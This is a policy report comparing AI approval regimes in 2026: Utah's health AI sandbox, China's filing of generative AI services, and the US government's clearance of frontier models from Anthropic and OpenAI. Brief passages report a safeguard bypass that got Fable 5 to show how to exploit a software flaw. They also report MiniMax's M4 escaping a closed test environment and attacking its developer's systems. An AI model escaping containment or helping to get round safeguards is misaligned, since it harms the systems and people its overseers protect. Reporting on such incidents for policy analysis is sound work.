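Utah loosens supervision of its health AI pilots in stages. Under the agreement with Legion Health, which uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions, a doctor reviews the first 250 requests before anything reaches a pharmacy. The Utah Department of Commerce says the doctor must agree with the AI in more than 98% of them, which allows at most four disagreements. Doctors review the next 1,000 requests after prescriptions go to the pharmacy, and must agree in more than 99%, which allows at most nine. If the AI meets both thresholds, reviewers check only random samples each month.

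These numbers are large enough to reveal common mistakes but too small to reliably reveal rare ones. If the AI made a dangerous error once in every 1,000 requests, the chance of seeing none would be 78% in the first 250 requests and 29% in all 1,250. The office limits the damage a rare error could do by excluding controlled substances, emergencies and unstable patients. It has also tightened its agreement with Doctronic, which previously needed 250 prescriptions in total before it could seek lighter supervision and now needs 250 in each group of medicines, so a good record with allergy pills no longer counts towards heart drugs.

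Utah's medical board wanted the Doctronic pilot halted, Constantin (2026) reports in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied to the board that the pilot was a closely monitored way to collect evidence for legislators. According to Hooper Lundy, the reported incidents ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". State officials also told the board that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as with each other, and that the AI's mistakes were generally on the cautious side.

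The pilot continued, and the board later set up a working group to advise on proposals. In October, the state approved the three new pilots, which cover prescription refills, first prescriptions for acne and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). According to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026), all three could eventually operate without human review.

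The office is more open to criticism for its evidence than for regulatory capture. Companies supply the monthly figures on their own products. The office says it checks the important ones, but when officials spoke to the board, they were still describing independent validation as an improvement yet to be made. The argument for capture is that the office has a duty to promote innovation as well as protect the public, and that it went ahead over doctors' objections. But doctors may have their own reasons to resist a machine that does part of their job.

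### A way to write better rules, or a way round them

The strongest argument for sandboxes is that regulators learn from them. A legislature that has never seen an AI renew prescriptions cannot know how many renewals a doctor should check, but Utah can now base a rule on actual cases. On 24 November 2026 the office published a draft bill on clinical AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the bill defines proper review by a clinician, and that checking only a sample or rushing because of too many cases would not qualify.

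The draft would also require a sandbox agreement for any AI that operates in Utah and acts before a clinician has reviewed its output. For these products, the sandbox would change from a voluntary exemption from old rules to a required approval, and the office would have to decide what to do when their agreements expire. No agreement could waive liability for malpractice.

Small companies can gain too, since a start-up may not be able to afford lawyers to work out how a 40-year-old rule applies to its product. But the companies that gain most will be those that hear about the scheme early and can write a 50-page proposal. Regular meetings let them influence how officials understand the technology, and possibly the rule that their later competitors must follow. Publishing agreements helps outsiders spot favouritism, though it does not show which applicants the office rejected or why.

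A temporary exemption can also last so long that it replaces the law. The time limits vary a great deal.

| Scheme | Usual or maximum length | If the regulator does not reply |
|---|---|---|
| UK financial sandbox | Usually up to 6 months | No test |
| EU real-world testing (Article 60) | 12 months with extension | Test may usually start after 30 days |
| Utah | 3 years with two extensions | No test |
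| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | 10 years with four renewals | Waiver may go ahead after 90 days |

A payments app can be tested in six months. A ten-year exemption would last longer than modern chatbots have existed, and a company that had one would have little reason to prepare for the rule to apply again.

### A bank's chatbot and a dangerous model

Suppose a bank's chatbot gives one customer in 100 advice that costs them £500. If ten million customers use it, they lose £50 million in total. In a sandbox with 1,000 customers, they lose £5,000, which the bank can repay, and ten complaints are enough to reveal the fault. Ending the test then prevents further losses.

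Suppose a frontier model could help someone cause a pandemic, and one user in a million would try. A full release to ten million users would almost certainly reach at least one such person, while a test with 1,000 users would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching one. But if that person succeeded, the harm would be as large as after a full release. If a pandemic did $10 trillion of harm and every attempt worked, the expected harm of the small test would be $10 billion, and a trial with 1,000 users is unlikely to benefit society that much. The test would probably also fail to reveal the danger, because 1,000 honest users have no reason to ask for a weapon.

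Choosing users carefully helps more than limiting their number, and developers relied on careful selection when they gave certain organisations early access to frontier models in 2026. But selecting users does not prevent theft or harm during internal deployment, and a time limit does not help once someone has copied the model's parameters.

Sandboxes can still be useful for some applications of frontier models, including the medical ones in Utah. There, the likely harm falls on individual patients, and doctors can often correct it. The Utah office says it is less willing to test a product when a wrong answer would do more harm and the harm would be harder to undo. A regulator that followed this principle would want evidence from closed testing of what a frontier model can do before letting even a few customers use it.

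## China's registration of generative AI services

A company that wants to offer a chatbot or an image generator to the public in mainland China generally needs permission from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Unlike joining a regulatory sandbox, getting this permission is compulsory. By 31 October 2026 the CAC had cleared 1,245 services, and its local offices had registered another 955 products built on them. This is by far the largest record of a government deciding case by case whether AI products may reach the public.

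### From application to filing number

The legal basis is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. Their aims include the healthy development of generative AI and the protection of "national security and social public interests" (unofficial translation in Digital Policy Alert's *China*). A draft from that April would have required every provider to apply for a security assessment before serving the public. The final version requires one only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). This roughly means services that could influence what large numbers of people think or do, and it normally includes general chatbots.

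The company assesses its own training data, model and safeguards, then sends the results to the internet regulator's office in its province. That office examines the file, can test the model with its own questions, and passes the application to the CAC for a national decision. If the CAC is satisfied, it issues a registration number and adds the service to a public register. The company must then display the model's name and number in its product.

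Chinese regulators call this procedure filing (备案), which usually means lodging documents for the record. It works as approval because a company can't lawfully open its service until the filing is complete, and the CAC can withhold the number while it has concerns about the model's answers. *企业AI备案了吗？* (朱 and 吕, 2026), a guide by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Jincheng Tongda, describes filing as a step that a product must complete before it can operate properly, and warns companies that their other duties continue afterwards.

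Products that call an already filed model directly, for example through an API, go through a simpler process called registration (登记), which the provincial office handles alone because the underlying model has already passed review. According to the lawyers 朱 and 吕, a company can write its own prompts or connect the model to its own documents and still use this process. A company that runs an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers needs the full review, and a company that substantially retrains a filed model may need it too. No published rule defines how much retraining counts as substantial. 朱 and 吕 suggest asking whether the parameters have changed, whether the model's abilities have changed much, and who controls the result. Two provincial offices could easily answer those questions differently for the same product.

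### Thirty-one risks and a 90% pass mark

The tests come from a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a full translation by a research centre at Georgetown University. The standard is formally only recommended, but according to its introduction, one of its purposes is to support filing and registration. It lists 31 types of risk in five groups, and each company must write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers them all.

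| Group of risks | Types | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, harm to health | 140 |
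| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Gross errors or useless answers in medicine or finance | 40 |

Testers put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model and read the answers. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks, so a model can pass with 100 bad answers out of 1,000. An automated check of another 1,000 answers must reach the same rate.

A model could score well on that test by refusing to discuss anything sensitive, so the standard also limits refusals. The company writes 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and testers draw at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects.

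The standard also covers training data. A company must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must also manually check at least 4,000 items of training data, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable.

Numerical pass marks like these should produce more consistent decisions than an ethics board's judgement of what is reasonable. But each company writes its own questions, so it can raise its score by writing easy ones. Officials can correct for this by asking harder questions, but then the questions depend on which officials an applicant gets.

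A 90% pass mark makes some sense for ordinary bad content, because one offensive answer reaches one user and the service's filters may catch it first, but much less for catastrophic misuse. If one answer in 1,000 gave working instructions for a biological weapon and the rest were harmless, the model would still pass with a score of 99.9%.

### Sixty-seven filings a month

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and the number added that year; the 2024 totals are the difference between them. The April 2026 figures come from 朱 and 吕, and the August figures from 第一财经's business news report *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The CAC published the October figures in its notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

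| Date | Services filed | Products registered | New filings a month | New registrations a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 | – | – |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | 37 | 28 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 | 30 | 24 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | 61 | 50 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 67 | 112 |

The monthly columns show the average since the previous row. The CAC now completes more filings in a month than the FDA approves novel drugs in a year. It can do this partly because the companies run most of the tests, the provinces do the first review, and a model's answers to 2,000 questions take far less time to check than the records of a clinical trial. Many of the filed services are narrow products for a single industry. The register shows that a government can process AI services in large numbers, but most of those decisions were much easier than a decision about a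 frontier model would be.

Waiting times are harder to establish. In February 2026, Beijing officials said that the average filing time for the city's companies had fallen from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). They credited one-to-one guidance for applicants. The officials were reporting on their own work and did not say whether the two months included companies' preparation time. An average for completed filings also leaves out companies that gave up. Two months is quick by the FDA's standards, but it would be a serious delay for a developer that releases a new model every three or four months.

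Updates may not make this worse, because the standard lets a company reassess its own model after an important upgrade and does not require it to wait for a new decision. The CAC's latest notice lists one amended filing and 133 new ones, so most updates probably go ahead on the company's own assessment. Some changes still go back to the regulator. 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a report that Apple completed a filing in November to add tablets and laptops to its Apple Intelligence service.

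The register also omits products whose makers never applied. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against abuses of AI, and one of its first targets was failure to file or register. 朱 and 吕 report that regulators acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents in the first phase. At the end of April, the register contained about 1,400 filed services and registered products. Many of the 14,000 may have broken other rules, so we can't calculate a rate of evasion from these numbers, but they suggest that approving services is a small task compared with policing the rest of the market. The campaign may also explain why registrations rose so sharply later in the year.

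### The public interest according to the CAC

The Interim Measures mention the public interest, but the review doesn't apply a public interest test like the pathogen panel's, and nobody has to show that a chatbot's benefits exceed its risks. The closest requirement is that a company justify the "necessity, applicability, and safety" of using generative AI in its chosen fields, which assessors check by reading the company's description of the service.

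In practice, serving the public interest means avoiding the 31 risks. Some of them, such as privacy violations and discrimination, would appear on most countries' lists. But the first group includes criticism that might harm the national image, alongside terrorism. The procedure gives citizens who think open discussion of the government's failures is in the public interest no way to argue this before the CAC decides. The CAC is also the office of a Communist Party commission, so it has little independence from the politicians whose reputation it protects.

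This looks like capture by politicians under the definition used for the other regimes. Unlike in a case such as Aduhelm, however, there is no sign that anyone diverted the regulator from its purpose, since political control of content is part of the job the government gave it.

Chinese officials describe the regime as support for the industry. The CAC's notices give its purpose as promoting both the innovative development of generative AI and its orderly use. 朱 and 吕 offer a more practical explanation, that regulators need to know who made each model and which public products use it. The officials can reasonably point to the register's growth, since hundreds of companies launch services each year despite compulsory review, but that growth is not evidence of how many others dropped a product or made it duller to pass.

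Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that China's light registration scheme became a licensing regime once officials began withholding approval over a model's politics. Loesel therefore warns against government review of American models and expects any such power to expand. China's rules for algorithms did begin with registration after launch, but the first draft of its generative AI rules already required an assessment before launch, and the final version covered fewer services than the draft. Loesel's stronger point is that a power to block products for one reason can be used for another. The CAC could withhold the same filing number because of a model's answers about history or its ability to write malware.

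Companies also have some influence. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the standard their models must meet, along with universities and a police ministry research institute. The companies' knowledge probably made the tests more workable, but their involvement also let large developers shape rules that smaller rivals have to follow. Local governments have an incentive to promote registration. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) presents the city's 200-odd filed models, about 30% of the national total, as an achievement. 羊城晚报's *三年增长23倍！一图看懂广东备案大模型"加速度* (2026) similarly celebrates Guangdong's rise from eight filings in 2023 to 195 by September 2026. A provincial office that coaches local companies through the review has less reason to look for grounds to stop them, although the CAC makes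 the final decision.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the Cyberspace Administration of China treats companies alike. It publishes the services it has cleared, but its notices don't include the number of refusals or any reasons for its decisions. Applicants have nothing like the FDA's rejection letters to learn from. No one seems to have tested whether provincial offices would reach the same decision about the same model.

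### Cyberattacks, biological weapons and the limits of the review

None of the 31 risks is specifically about cyberattacks or biological weapons. An answer that promoted terrorism or endangered someone's health could still count as a failure. But counting failures doesn't measure how much damage a skilled and persistent attacker could do with the model.

An earlier version of the requirements, reproduced in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), came closer. It told companies to be cautious about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons. It set no test for any of these, and the 2025 standard omits the passage.

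In July, Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reported that the authorities had started to build a safety benchmark to address concerns including data leaks and hallucinations. In September the government issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) describes as a set of principles. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reports plans for standards that would apply from the development stage, prompted partly by fears that AI could escape human control, but gives no timetable. China would need tests that could recognise a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, but it would not need a new approval gate to hold one back, as the title of Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release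 gate is already built* (2026) implies.

An approval system for high-risk AI development might also need to apply at an earlier stage than China's registration does. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude research and development that is not offered to the public. A company can start a training run of any size, or give a model to its own staff, without a filing number. Publishing a model's parameters is not obviously a service, so the duty to file falls mainly on whoever later uses them to serve the Chinese public. Users in other countries can run the same model without the CAC's permission.

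Some developers now set their own limits on their models' most dangerous abilities. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that MiniMax's M4 model broke modern cryptographic schemes that nobody had publicly broken before. In tests, the model also combined software flaws to escape a closed environment and attack the company's own systems. MiniMax withheld some of these abilities from the public version and offers them separately to a small number of research institutions in China. DeepSeek has published a policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. Ma presents both measures as the companies' own decisions. Officials may have privately encouraged these measures, but the published filing tests would not have required either.

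## The US government's clearance of frontier models in 2026

American law does not require a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model. But in June 2026, a government order led Anthropic to take two new models offline for 19 days, and OpenAI agreed to delay the public release of one of its own models for about two weeks. Officials negotiated with each company until the government was satisfied. China's regulator uses a published list of risks and numerical pass marks to decide whether to clear AI services, but American officials had published no comparable criteria.

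### From Mythos to an executive order

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Defenders can use that ability to repair systems, but attackers can also use it to break in, so Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) traces the government's new interest in reviewing models to this announcement.

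In May, officials discussed checking new models much as the FDA checks drugs. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the programme was delayed for weeks by infighting over how strict and compulsory it should be. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

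The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review. They had to develop classified tests of how capable AI models are at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government would pick those partners together.

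The 30-day limit covers only the time before the trusted partners get the model. The order does not limit how long the developer should then wait before releasing it to everyone else, and OpenAI's delay came at this later stage. The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might escape review.

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order creates no licensing power, but section 5 leaves agencies all their existing powers under other laws and prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

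### Three days after release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release.

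Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of the safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, barring it from giving foreign nationals access to either model without an export licence. According to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter, Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

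Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was minor, reporting that many weaker models could find the same software flaws. The researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one of those flaws, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. If this is right, blocking Fable 5 removed little danger, because an attacker could have used another model. A regulator applying the decision rule *B* > *p* × *H* should count only the harm that this release adds.

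Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Officials may also have worried more about what somebody might find next than about the reported bypass. Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, so a thorough bypass would have given the public something close to the restricted model. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions a possible fear that a group linked to China would gain access to Mythos this way, but only anonymous sources support this. Because a shutdown could be reversed within days and a successful attack on a hospital or power station could not, the government had a reason to act before the evidence was complete, but not to withhold the evidence from the company.

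### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of technology with military uses. It mostly does this through published rules and lists, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular export.

If an American company gives controlled source code to a foreign engineer in California, US law can treat this as an export to the engineer's home country, even though the code hasn't left the United States. The letter to Anthropic extended this idea to people who only use a model. Anthropic would have needed a licence before answering a question from a student in Toronto, a French tourist in Boston or a foreign member of its own staff.

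The order's licensing requirement covered only some users, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans. The restriction on foreign employees also affected internal deployment, which an ordinary requirement for approval before release would not affect.

The legal basis was doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a power to impose temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis to worry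 about those services, but found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

The government would also have to show that using a model counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export if the customer did not receive the underlying technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable 5 users send questions and get answers without seeing the model's parameters.

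The government would probably reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on huge numbers of its answers. Anthropic itself has complained about Chinese companies doing this. But the export rules already cover a similar case. A company in the United States can give a foreigner the finished, machine-readable version of a program without it counting as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer could reconstruct some of the source code from it.

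A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, which may leave a court with little to decide. Members of Congress also had questions about the order. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick, says the order appears to be a "significant new application" of export controls that could affect the wider AI industry.

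### How Fable 5 came back

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 remained blocked. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government knew who would be using it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

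The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. The company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked ordinary customers' harmless programming requests more often.

Anthropic says that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why Fable 5 was too dangerous on 12 June but acceptable on 30 June. The new filter may explain the change, but the government never published the level of safety it wanted.

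Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- give selected agencies early access to major new models and their safeguards
- quickly report serious bypasses and patterns of misuse
- provide staff and computing power for joint research and government testing
- help to develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Anthropic's offer of computing power could make government testers partly dependent on a company whose products they assess. Drug companies also pay for much of the FDA's work, but they do so under rules that Congress sets for the whole industry. Anthropic made the offer while negotiating over its own models, and nobody announced what a competitor would have to provide.

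Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score how serious a bypass is. The draft has four criteria: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how little effort it needs and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first. If a shared scale had existed in June, it could have shown whether officials disagreed with Anthropic about the facts or about how much danger to accept. However, large developers would help write the test, as with China's national standard.

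### OpenAI waits for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing its next model, GPT-5.6, with officials since before Fable 5 went offline. In late June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to give the model to only a few partners at first. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

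OpenAI agreed to stagger the release of GPT‑5.6. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026) describes a preview for a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Other accounts give the government a larger role. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reports that customers needed officials' clearance before they could use the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that the administration would approve customers case by case.

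If so, officials were assessing the users as well as the model. This can make a test much safer, since a bank or power company is less likely to launch a cyberattack than an anonymous customer. But early access also helps a company find its own security flaws before its competitors can find theirs. TechSpot found the criteria for customers unclear, so a company left off the list could not tell whether it had failed a security check or lacked contacts in Washington.

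GPT-5.6 did not reach the "critical" level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests could not cover every way people might use the model. It accepted the preview as a temporary measure but did not want this kind of government process to become the long-term default.

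CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a source confirmed the government's agreement on 7 July. OpenAI released the model to the public two days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with the US government, but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). He expected the review of OpenAI's next model to go much more smoothly because the company now understood the process. A developer new to the process would lack that experience and could not learn from OpenAI's unpublished changes.

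### Eighteen days and eleven days

In the table, Anthropic's wait starts from the order of 12 June, and OpenAI's from 26 June, the day it had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | 3 days after release | Before release |
| Form of the restriction | Order backed by penalties | Request |
| Who had access at first | No customers | A small group of partners |
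| First easing | Mythos 5 for selected partners, after 14 days | None reported |
| Government agreement to full return or release | 18 days | 11 days |
| Public access | 19 days (Fable 5) | 13 days |

These decisions were fast. The FDA aims to review a standard application for a novel drug in ten months, and officials in Beijing reported that filing an AI service took two months on average. But the US model reviews took up the time of very senior officials. Altman dealt with both Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Cabinet secretaries might be able to do this for a few models a year, but not for dozens.

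The executive order could also make later reviews slower. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and then held a preview as long as GPT-5.6's, the developer would wait about six weeks, though it could use some of that time for its own tests.

The two companies were treated quite differently, although their models reportedly had similar abilities. OpenAI could prepare its customers for a delay, while Anthropic, under threat of prosecution, had only hours to withdraw a product that people were already using.

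The difference may have innocent explanations. By late June, the government had already dealt with one dispute and could raise its concerns before the next launch. Cooperation before release doesn't explain the difference by itself. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials for some time, but Anthropic says it also worked closely with several agencies as they developed the approach in the executive order.

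The companies' responses to the government may explain more. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a senior official who said that the company's handling of problems with the release had led to the order. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If that report is correct, the government asked Anthropic first and used its legal powers when that failed. OpenAI received its own request less than two weeks later, knowing what had happened to Anthropic.

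Retaliation is another possible explanation. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. But the government also restricted OpenAI, which had no such dispute with the Pentagon, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic in under three weeks. The timing and form of the decisions can't show what motivated them, because there are only two companies to compare and they differ in several ways.

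Altman also responded to reports that OpenAI had offered the US government a 5% stake in the company, saying they contained "a lot of inaccuracies". A government that owned part of a developer would gain financially by clearing that developer's models before its competitors', even if no official intended favouritism.

### Voluntary review or licensing?

A White House official disputed that the administration had approved GPT-5.6. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, and said release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". The official also said that section 3(c) of the executive order bans compulsory licensing.

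Critics on the left and right think the government created a licensing system anyway. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, on the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, called the arrangement involuntary in practice. Its main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. Published requirements would have let Anthropic check Fable 5 against them before its launch and helped outsiders judge whether OpenAI had met the same standard.

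In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that the system might be worse than an FDA for AI, which Londoño also opposes. The FDA works under powers defined by Congress, makes decisions on technical grounds and gives companies a way to challenge them. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate in private after receiving only verbal evidence. The FDA does not always meet this ideal, as Aduhelm and the priority vouchers showed, but its published records helped outsiders see what had gone wrong.

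The left-leaning Center for American Progress worries most about favouritism. It says the White House could, for example, secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. It has no evidence that this has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It mainly objects to a president having this power without rules, disclosure or court review.

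Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the fullest public defence of the order at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler refused to confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House before the order. He said that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI was the part of the department that assessed models. His account answers the charge that officials simply acted on a phone call, but no one can check their reasoning because he didn't publish the evaluation.

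Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their formal agreement to send an "is informed" letter. BIS can therefore impose a licensing requirement more easily than a company can obtain the licence. This helps in an emergency, when waiting for three other departments could be dangerous, but it also removes a check on mistakes.

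Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order. This undermines the White House's claim that the companies decide for themselves, because a developer that declines the review risks an order like the one Anthropic received.

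In practice, the clearance process comes close to what Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation, because the government tests a model and can stop its release if it dislikes the results. It is less like a public interest test. Lutnick's letter of 26 June concerned the danger that the models would reach the wrong people and whether the safeguards were adequate. No official published a comparison of that danger with the models' benefits to the public. Benefits probably did influence who got access first, since many of the chosen partners defend critical infrastructure.

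The government's case is stronger on speed and risk than on its claim that the system is voluntary. Models with these abilities appeared within weeks of each other, and ordinary rulemaking would have taken far longer. Both developers also accepted that the government should have some role. Altman said testing was good if it was "understandable, fair and quick", and the 2026 reviews met at least the last condition. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a clear and transparent process. Several bills would replace the informal arrangement with such a law, and they raise constitutional questions of their own.

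### A secret framework

The executive order's 60-day period ended on 1 August. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was finished and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

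The government has sound reasons to keep some of the clearance process secret. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do well on them without making the models safer, and attackers could learn which weaknesses most worry the government. But *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that export rules have long combined classified assessments with public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a chip. The government could similarly publish the kinds of ability that lead to a review and keep the test questions secret.

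De Mooy also wants a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government used a specific legal power to stop it. In Biber and Ruhl's terms, the model would be permitted until prohibited. A developer could then release a harmful model because the agency ran out of time, which would matter most for an open-weight model.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the fact that the NSA director both helps to set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The article proposes independent testing by research centres that already do classified work for the government and do not rely on AI companies for funding. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The article also recommends public criteria for trusted partners, based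 on what an organisation does.

The secrecy affects some developers more than others. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House previewed the framework with selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The companies at the preview could start preparing for a review while the others did not know whether their models were covered. This would give the large companies an advantage even if officials applied the framework fairly. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the document.

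On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The announcement followed a meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. This is a broader group than the companies that saw the framework, but consulting it would not give developers a published standard to meet or a way to appeal.

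The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown about it. One unknown was whether participating developers could still share their models with foreign governments. This matters for safety as well as diplomacy, since British testers had helped examine Fable 5 before its release.

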